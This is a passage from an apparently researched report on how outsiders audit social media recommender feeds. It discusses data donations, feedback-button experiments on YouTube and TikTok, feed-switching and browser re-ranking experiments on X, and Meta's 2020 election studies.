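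Extensions lose participants too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 17,095 people installed the extension between July and September 2024, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. 5,294 still had it on 10 January.

Dropout was not random in Yang and colleagues' data. Users classed as highly likely to be addicted made up 27% of the survey but 36% of the donors. Part of the reason may be that donors needed at least 90 days of viewing in their history, which excludes many light users. An auditor who relied on these donors would overestimate how much the average user watches.

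Age and gender are often skewed as well. In Masood and colleagues' sample, 60% of donors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 36% of TikTok's users, and only 4% were 35 or older, compared with 30%. Masood and colleagues still call the sample a close representation of TikTok's audience. Researchers can correct for age by giving older donors more weight, but four people would then represent nearly a third of TikTok's users. They can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as distrust of researchers.

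Recruitment also affects how representative the donors are. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their donors were from Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. The Post relied on its own readers, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, expects extensions to attract a less representative group than exports because only people keen on auditing will install them.

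Paying people for their data also attracts cheats. Zannettou and colleagues caught 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate donations under different email addresses. They looked up the videos to check for invented histories and found none.

### Holes in the record

To test whether the exports are complete, Karnam and colleagues ran bots on each platform for about 30 sessions and compared the bots' logs with the exports. TikTok's exports contained every view and like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of views. Instagram's covered the home feed fully but left out every video the bots had watched in Reels, its short-video feed. An auditor who relied on Instagram's exports would miss one of its main recommenders.

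A good result in one test doesn't guarantee complete files elsewhere. The TikTok records of most bots in Mosnar and colleagues' study lacked likes and follows. All 347 histories in Zannettou and colleagues' study lacked likes for the same two months, probably because of a fault at TikTok. Only 66 of Masood and colleagues' 100 donors had a list of likes.

Exports also vary between users. Some TikTok users received about 180 days of history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France.

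Deleted videos leave a less obvious gap in the data. TikTok's file contains only links, so researchers have to look up each video, and by then some have disappeared. Zannettou and colleagues could retrieve details for 83% of the videos, Yang and colleagues for 88%, and Masood and colleagues for about 70%. TikTok removed some of the missing videos, so a study of harmful content may lose some of the worst examples.

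### Being watched, and watching others

People may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording them. Exports largely avoid this problem because most of the behaviour took place before the donor heard of the study, but extensions and screen capture do not. For instance, the Horus volunteers knew they would receive a report on the political diversity of their feeds, which might have made some of them read more widely. Researchers could measure the effect by also collecting an export from each volunteer and comparing behaviour before and after installation.

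Donors also hand over information about people who never agreed to take part. In Zannettou and colleagues' study, 295 donors supplied 43,642 records of followers, about 148 each. The donation software deleted private messages on the donor's device before uploading anything, and donors could withhold their lists of followers. Such filtering protects third parties, but it limits audits of platforms where friends' posts make up much of the feed. If researchers delete those posts, they can no longer tell what the recommender placed above or below them.

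### From exposure to cause

Suppose dieting videos rise from 2% to 20% of a donor's TikTok history in January. TikTok may have pushed them, the donor may have searched for them after New Year, or creators may have posted more of them. The history could look the same in each case. A larger sample wouldn't separate these explanations, because every donor's history reflects both the recommender's choices and the donor's own.

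Researchers need a comparison to separate the two. They can assign volunteers to different conditions at random, as Mozilla did when it tested YouTube's user controls, or change what volunteers see. They can also record two feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed such pairs, which Milli and colleagues had collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. About 77% of these users leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning users with a similar left-leaning one.

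In this balanced sample, tweets from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts were also more visible in the algorithmic feed, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The comparison is between two feeds that the same person could have opened at the same time, so the user's own politics can't explain the difference.

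The pairs are less informative about why the feeds differed. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how agitating their posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and whether the accounts were verified. Twitter's software may have favoured accounts that Musk noticed, or it may already have been promoting them when he noticed them.

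## Do feeds show people what they say they want?

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the paired Twitter feeds of 806 people, who had also rated the tweets in those feeds. Their ratings allow the most direct outside test of misalignment.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues recruited these people between 11 and 27 February 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to be American adults who used Chrome, opened Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their engagement-based timeline and covered the page while it did so, to stop them from reading ahead. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. They left out advertisements and private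 tweets.

Each participant then answered questions about these roughly twenty tweets, with the two timelines mixed in random order. For every tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"). If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and whether its author was hostile to an opposing side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

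The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
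| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Only the last two rows test stated preference. If answers on the three-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of −0.18 would equal one political tweet in seven dropping a step, say from "yes" to "indifferent". The overall gain of 0.06 would equal about one tweet in 21 rising a step.

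So Twitter's ranking went against its users' stated wishes for political tweets, but not for tweets in general. Even overall, although it drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, it was barely better than a list sorted by time at showing people tweets they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform, but that extra time evidently didn't mean they wanted the political tweets that came with it.

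The results also show why an auditor can't use anger to measure dissatisfaction. Some people want to read news that makes them angry, and readers rated tweets from the engagement-based timeline slightly higher overall even though they felt angrier after reading them.

Participants' own politics may have affected how they judged an author's tone, so Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets and got similar results. The findings also held when they analysed fewer tweets per timeline, down to the first five. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The difference in political tweets may come partly from tweets by accounts the participants didn't follow, as in other comparisons with a chronological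 feed.

### What happened when users' answers set the order

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the ten with the highest scores, and broke ties at random.

People would rate a timeline built from their own ratings higher, so the difference in content matters more. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, it had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

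But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement-based one. If Twitter had given these users what they asked for, they might therefore have found it more pleasant but seen less of what their opponents think.

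This side effect can be avoided. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an opposing side, hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more of their own side than in the other timelines. The pool of twenty tweets is also a serious limitation. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, which participants might have welcomed. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own group.

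The third timeline can't show how well a real platform could do, because it used ratings that people gave after reading the tweets. A platform would have to predict those ratings for tweets nobody has rated, and most users never fill in a survey.

### Why two tests of YouTube's buttons disagree

Users also state a preference when they press "not interested", and they do it without a researcher asking. An auditor can check whether the feed then changes. The button prevented an estimated 11% of unwanted recommendations in one test on YouTube and removed an estimated 88% in another.

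The lower figure is from *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history, or nothing. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected one.

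The higher figure comes from *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023). The researchers had each sock puppet account watch 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the political right. They then used each account to try one method of removing the topic from its recommendations, repeating it 40 times, and recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

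| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the controls | 6,147 volunteers | 139 sock puppets |
| Uses per account | About 5 on average | Up to 40 in a row |
| Viewing in the meantime | Whatever the volunteer liked | None, for most methods |
| What counted as unwanted | Videos similar to the rejected one | Videos from any channel on the topic |
| Where | Homepage and sidebar | Homepage |
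| "Not interested" | 11% fewer | 88% fewer |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% fewer | 49% fewer |
| Remove from watch history | 29% fewer | 77% fewer |
| "Dislike" | 12% fewer | 30% or 45% fewer, depending on the video disliked |

The most important difference is how persistently the accounts gave feedback. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers rejected 30,314 videos in nearly seven months, or about five per person who used the button. A sock puppet sent YouTube the same feedback up to 40 times within hours, and never watched anything that contradicted it. A volunteer might reject a video about the war in Ukraine on Monday and watch two more on the same subject on Tuesday. Such viewing can weaken the measured effect of rejecting videos, but it can't produce a false one, because random assignment spreads it evenly across Mozilla's groups.

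The buttons' effect also depends on where recommendations appear. In the sidebar next to a video on the unwanted topic, Liu and colleagues found that "not interested" reduced recommendations on that topic by only 9%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the video now playing largely determines what appears beside it. Mozilla's estimate combines the sidebar with the homepage, but Mozilla also found that the buttons worked somewhat better on the homepage.

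These differences explain the gap for "not interested" better than they explain why the buttons ranked differently in the two tests. "Don't recommend channel" did best in Mozilla's test but was well behind "not interested" in the other. Liu and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated the blocked channels, but other channels on the same topic remained or took their place. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's analysis of its experiment, reports that the button did best even when the rejected and recommended videos came from different channels, so its lead in Mozilla's test was probably not just due to similar videos often coming from the same channel.

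Both headline figures need some caution. Liu and colleagues used five accounts per topic for each method, so the 88% is based on about 200 recommendations before and 200 after. The effect also varied by topic. "Not interested" cut alt-right recommendations from 18% to zero, but political-left recommendations only from 28% to 10%.

Mozilla's percentages come from video pairs, most of which its software had selected for human checking, and research assistants judged 22% of these pairs to be bad. Across all pairs in the group whose button did nothing, Mozilla estimated that about 2.3% were bad. If "not interested" prevented 11% of those, the rate would fall to about 2.0%. Similar videos aren't always unwanted, either. One volunteer rejected a video about twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended one about opening scenes from the same channel. The volunteer may have hated horror,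 or may only have wanted to avoid spoilers. Mozilla acknowledges that pressing the button once needn't rule out a whole topic, and that what people watched later may have justified some of the recommendations.

YouTube rejected the study, saying in a statement quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022) that it "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". The experiment doesn't establish Mozilla's conclusion that YouTube isn't really interested in what its users want. A recommender that treats one button press as weak evidence compared with hundreds of hours of viewing may be making a reasonable prediction, even if the user meant the press as an instruction.

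Mozilla's evidence also suggests that the design of YouTube's controls reduces how much feedback people give. Excluding the heaviest users of the controls, people gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched when they had a visible one-click button, and 23 times when they had only YouTube's own controls. The button did not lead people to watch fewer videos. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent adult American users of YouTube, 44% didn't know that the "not interested" option existed. An auditor therefore can't treat a lack of complaints through YouTube's own controls as evidence that people are content.

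### TikTok, Instagram and X

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the "not interested" button in TikTok's mobile app, which users can find only by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video. To compare the button with skipping videos, the researchers needed several accounts with identical histories. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then replayed those messages from new accounts. TikTok recommended about as many cooking videos to the new accounts as to the original.

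In a preliminary test, the researchers cloned an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped everything, and 4.75% for clones that marked each one "not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown interest in cooking. The button worked very well by this measure, but the clones that used it, like the sock puppets on YouTube, pressed it every time.

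The main experiment had five runs for each of three topics. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept skipping or pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues call it a "relapse" if the account that went back then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
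|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, warns that unwanted topics may return within minutes once people stop pressing "Not Interested". But the accounts in the experiment also started watching the topic again when they stopped pressing. In ten of the 15 runs, the effect of the earlier presses seems to have lasted even then, although each comparison used only one pair of accounts, so a modest relapse could have gone unnoticed.

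Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argues in the same article that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the DSA. The experiment gives that charge fairly weak support, since the button usually worked. However, Kaplan and colleagues don't dismiss users who say that it failed them. A statistically significant reduction can still fall short of what someone expected, and few people would use the button as persistently as a script does. The European Commission makes a broader complaint about TikTok's feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from November 2026.

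The available result for Instagram is less favourable to the platform. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's safety campaign group Fairplay, describes tests of the accounts that Instagram offers teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, ran the tests in March 2025 and verified them in June and July with a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Instagram recommended sexual, violent and self-harm content to the test accounts, and using "not interested" did not significantly change the type of content. The tests concerned material that Instagram had promised to keep from teenagers, so they are better evidence about safety than about whether feeds match users' tastes. Meta had dismissed an earlier test of this kind by The Wall Street Journal as artificial and unlike the way teenagers use the app.

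X's published formula gives "not interested" a negative weight, which shows that this feedback lowers a post's score but not whether a user would notice the effect.

Real users also press these buttons for reasons that auditors don't simulate. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people give feedback to recommenders, 21 participants used "not interested", mostly to stop similar posts. One said they marked many similar recommendations this way to get more niche content. That person may have liked the topic but seen too much of it.

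### How far can an auditor trust what people say?

All of these tests rely on what users say they want. One objection is that people describe who they would like to be. Someone may say "yes" to a long article on pension reform and never open it, in which case a feed that ignores the answer may reflect what they want more accurately than the answer does.

The Twitter ratings are some evidence that people weren't trying to look high-minded. If they had been, they should have turned down hostile tweets regardless of which side the tweets attacked. Instead, they mostly turned down attacks on their own side, which seems to be an honest preference, though an unflattering one.

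The answers depend on how the question is asked, though. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify hostile and negative content but should not. An auditor who relied on that general question would conclude that people want less hostility, whereas ratings of actual tweets suggest that they want less hostility towards themselves. Even the question about single tweets is ambiguous, because a person who wants more tweets "like" a joke about a senator may want more jokes, more tweets by that author or more tweets about the senator.

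People might also answer differently on another day. Random variation makes a real difference between two timelines harder to detect but doesn't produce a false one, and because the tweets were mixed together, tiredness affected both timelines about equally. A consistent bias would be worse. If people enjoy political fights but don't like to admit it, they would mark down the angriest political tweets, which were more common in the engagement-based timeline, and Twitter would appear to be failing them when it was giving them what they enjoy. The survey can't rule this out. Repeating some of the tweets a few weeks later would at least show how stable people's answers are, and varying the question would show how much they depend on the wording.

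Ratings of single posts are weakest as a guide to long-term benefit, because harm can build up across posts. For example, watching 50 dieting videos may be harmful even if watching one is not. The Twitter survey also couldn't measure whether participants wanted to use Twitter less, because the re-ranked timeline always had ten tweets, even if a participant wanted only three.

Regret comes closer to a considered judgement, since people express it after they have seen the video. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers reported recommendations they wished they hadn't received, including a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*. Such reports show that YouTube sometimes recommends things people regret, but not how often, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. Questions about compulsive use concern people's total time on an app rather than single posts. Yang and colleagues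 found a high rate of likely addiction among TikTok users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that time on the app reflects what people want, but doesn't show which videos they would have been better off without.

Relapse is the hardest case for any standard that judges feeds by users' preferences. A person who marks betting videos "not interested" and watches them again a month later may have changed their mind or may have broken a resolution. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the click probably came from the person's reflective self, and the later viewing may have come from the impulsive one. TikTok receives the same signals in both cases, and so does an auditor using cloned accounts. An auditor working with volunteers can ask them whether they changed their minds or relapsed.

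## Can outsiders run experiments on real users' feeds?

To measure how a feed affects people, researchers have to change it for some of them, chosen at random, and compare them with everyone else. They can't measure this by asking volunteers what they want. Platforms run these experiments constantly as A/B tests. Outsiders can run them without a platform's help in three ways.

| Design | What researchers randomize | Main weakness |
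|---|---|---|
| Paying volunteers to switch feeds | Which of the platform's own feeds a person uses | The platform controls everything in both feeds |
| Re-ranking in the browser | The order of posts, and sometimes which posts appear | Researchers mostly work with posts the platform has already selected |
| Building a look-alike site | The recommendations themselves | People aren't using their own accounts |

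### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so an outsider could run an experiment by paying people to change a setting. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), with 4,965 active American users from the polling company YouGov's panel. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and paid $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for a final survey. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

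Before the experiment, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for chronological users (1,206 people, including those who stayed on the chronological feed for comparison) and switching it off for algorithmic users (3,759 people). The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Affective polarization means feeling warmer toward one's own party than toward the other.

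| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

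Only the first five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. Of the people assigned to switch it on, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

If opinions followed the feed, switching the algorithm off should have moved the combined measure by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and the larger sample makes it precise enough to rule out a full reversal. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed. Among participants who uploaded copies of both their feeds, those who had switched the algorithm on ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. Lum and Lazovich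 had produced this kind of carry-over in a simulation. The experiment suggests that it also happens on a real platform, and that comparing against a chronological feed can miss part of a recommender's effect.

The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the two groups. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older and more educated. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but reweighting couldn't account for unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control.

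This is strong evidence that X's algorithmic feed changed some users' opinions in 2023, but much weaker evidence that it worked against their interests. Their wellbeing didn't change measurably, they chose to follow the new accounts, and someone who has become more conservative may be glad of it. Gauthier and colleagues didn't ask users whether they welcomed the change.

### Re-ranking posts in the browser

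Researchers can test a feed that no platform offers by building it inside the user's browser. When a volunteer opens X on a computer, an extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. The control group's posts also go through the server but come back unchanged, so that both groups wait equally long.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

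The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
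| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The two treatments changed warmth by about the same amount, though one changed exposure to hostile posts much more. Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, so about 17 would have been hostile without treatment. One treatment removed roughly 15 of these, and the other added only about four. Adding a hostile post might therefore do more harm than removing one does good, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

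Most participants (74%) didn't notice any effect of the extension, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, which suggests they faded quickly.

In this first version of the paper, the treatments had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

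### Five new rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* applied the same technique to Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Its 9,386 participants received either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives. The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with ones that both sides would probably find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. According to the call for entries, testing one ranking would cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants.

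Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

This result is less certain than you might expect from such a large experiment. It passed the 5% significance threshold, but the team had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, at least one would still pass that threshold about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five alternatives point toward less polarization, which is reassuring, but they share one control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five alternatives would look beneficial.

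The findings on users' experience bear more directly on whether the normal feeds work against users. On average, people with the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the stereotype-defying posts. Both changes brought in material from accounts that people didn't follow. Mental wellbeing didn't change significantly. By users' own reports, the normal rankings were slightly better for them than these alternatives, although they were slightly worse for relations between the parties. A feed designed to satisfy users might have done better than the normal rankings, but the experiment didn't test one.

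The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage avoided most of this trade-off. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experience.

People also spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So researchers without access to X's data or model produced feeds that kept people on the site slightly longer than X's own feed did. X's ranking evidently wasn't maximizing these users' time on its website, either because X was optimizing for something else or because it was optimizing for time imperfectly.

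The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. The team found no sign that dropout differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results describe people willing to keep a research extension installed for months.

### A copy of YouTube

An outsider who builds the whole site knows exactly which recommendations each person received and why. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They let participants choose what to watch, but varied how partisan the recommendations were to create a "filter bubble", in which one side dominates the recommendations, or a "rabbit hole", in which the recommendations become more extreme.

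In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views. Liu, Hu and colleagues detected no polarizing effect from more partisan recommendations on either of the two political issues they studied.

This experiment is evidence against the idea that a single evening in a YouTube filter bubble would change many people's politics. Unlike a sock puppet audit, it doesn't show whether YouTube creates filter bubbles. It also doesn't show what happens to someone who watches such videos every evening for a year on an account that has learned their tastes.

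### The experiments run with Meta

Experiments on a platform's real feeds generally require the platform's collaboration, which companies rarely give (*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a 2025 commentary from CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre). Meta did collaborate around the 2020 US election, and the research teams included both independent academics and Facebook employees (Thorp and Vinson, *Context matters in social media*, 2024).

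In one of the resulting papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarization didn't change significantly. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, didn't change political attitudes either, according to an interview with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

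Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, so their results may not mean that feed algorithms have little political effect, although some readers took them that way. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes either. If years of algorithmic feeds had already influenced whom people followed on Facebook, three months of chronological order wouldn't have undone that influence. This remains a conjecture because nobody has run the opposite test on Facebook, which would switch the algorithm on.

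#### Did Facebook change the feed during the experiment?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also objected, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that the control group received an unusually cautious version of the normal algorithmic feed for part of the experiment, which the paper on the experiment didn't report. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud.

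The dispute is mainly about one result. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which makes the algorithm appear to protect users from such content. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

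The post-election period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so a 24% cut in untrustworthy content during those days would average about 13% over the whole experiment. A rough calculation suggests that without that cut, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The temporary changes would have needed to cut untrustworthy content by about 73% to eliminate the difference. The calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that both teams measured the same thing. In fact, Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

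Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system, which answers part of the objection. Because they assigned people at random and observed both groups over the same weeks, the experiment is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it ran that autumn. But readers could not have known that the algorithm was unusual that autumn, and many assumed the result applied to Facebook's ordinary feed. If the ordinary feed was worse, the experiment may also have understated its effect on attitudes.

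Bagchi and colleagues observe that researchers register their plans before an experiment, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew about a study could improve its feed until the study ended. Working independently of the company reduces that risk, since it may not know about the study, but ordinary updates can still change the algorithm partway through. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week experiment without their noticing.

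### From the feed to the ranking objective

When somebody on X switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, many things change at once. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the algorithm increased the share of posts from political activists by 27% and from entertainment accounts by 22%, reduced the share from news organisations by 58%, and added posts by strangers. The shift in opinions seems to have depended partly on users discovering new accounts. A recommender built to maximize stated preference would also show people new accounts, and it might have led the same users to the same activists.

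To attribute an effect to the ranking objective, an experimenter would have to rank the same posts once with the platform's weights and once with different ones. Browser re-ranking comes closer to this than switching feeds. When Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts, they kept X's selection of posts and changed only the order. But they reordered posts by content, not by changing the weights on likes or replies, so their result shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party without explaining why X had ranked those posts where it did.

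In their data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. This also complicates the usual explanation that hostile posts rise in feeds because they attract more engagement. An engagement objective might instead promote hostility by promoting political posts in general.

A browser extension also can't restore a post that the platform ranked too low for the browser to load, because it receives only the posts the platform has already chosen. Some of the alternative rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* added posts from elsewhere, but then the feeds differ in which posts they contain as well as in their order.

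### What short trials of individuals miss

Experiments like these compare individuals, but much of what critics fear happens between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials suit outcomes that are independent from person to person, and are poorly suited to outcomes of a whole system, such as a society's polarization. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a person's warmth toward the other party is:

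warmth = a + d × T + s × F

Here a is the person's usual warmth, T is 1 if the person has the new ranking and 0 if not, and F is the share of the person's contacts who have it. The direct effect of the new ranking is d, and s is its effect through other people, who may post less angrily once their own feeds are calmer. Random assignment gives both groups the same F on average, so the average difference in warmth between them is d. If the platform gave everyone the new ranking, warmth would rise by d + s. If d is 1.5 and s is 3, the experiment would measure an effect of 1.5 degrees, but the full effect would be 4.5.

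Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because a larger sample only measures d more precisely. Researchers would have to change the feeds of whole groups of connected users, which is hard to do without the platform. Creators' behaviour raises the same problem, since a few thousand people using a new extension won't lead a politician to change style. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that both mechanisms would strengthen the benefits of its rankings, but the experiment couldn't test this, and s could also be negative.

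Short trials can overestimate or underestimate lasting effects. Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after a week of altered feeds, so nobody knows whether the extra warmth would have grown over a year or disappeared within a month. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, most participants had the new rankings for more than three months, about as long as users usually take to adjust to a new algorithm. That is long enough to detect that adjustment, but not a slow change in a teenager's self-image or sleep.

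Small samples also make it hard to detect harm to a minority of users. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test reliably whether effects differed between groups. Suppose a feed lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation, a serious harm, but only for the 2% of users who are prone to eating disorders. The average effect across all users would be 0.01 standard deviations, well under half the change in polarization that *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* could only just detect with 9,386 people.

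## What may researchers collect without a platform's consent?

Most of the audits described so far collected data that the platform hadn't agreed to share, and terms of service often forbid this. X's terms, for example, ban scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without the company's written consent. Researchers used to have less need to break such rules, because some platforms gave them data voluntarily.

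### How access shrank

Until spring 2023, academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data in bulk. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission's ruling against X, describes the paid access that replaced it. Researchers got 10,000 posts for $100 a month or a million for $5,000, and larger volumes started at $42,000 a month. More than a hundred research projects stopped between April and November 2023.

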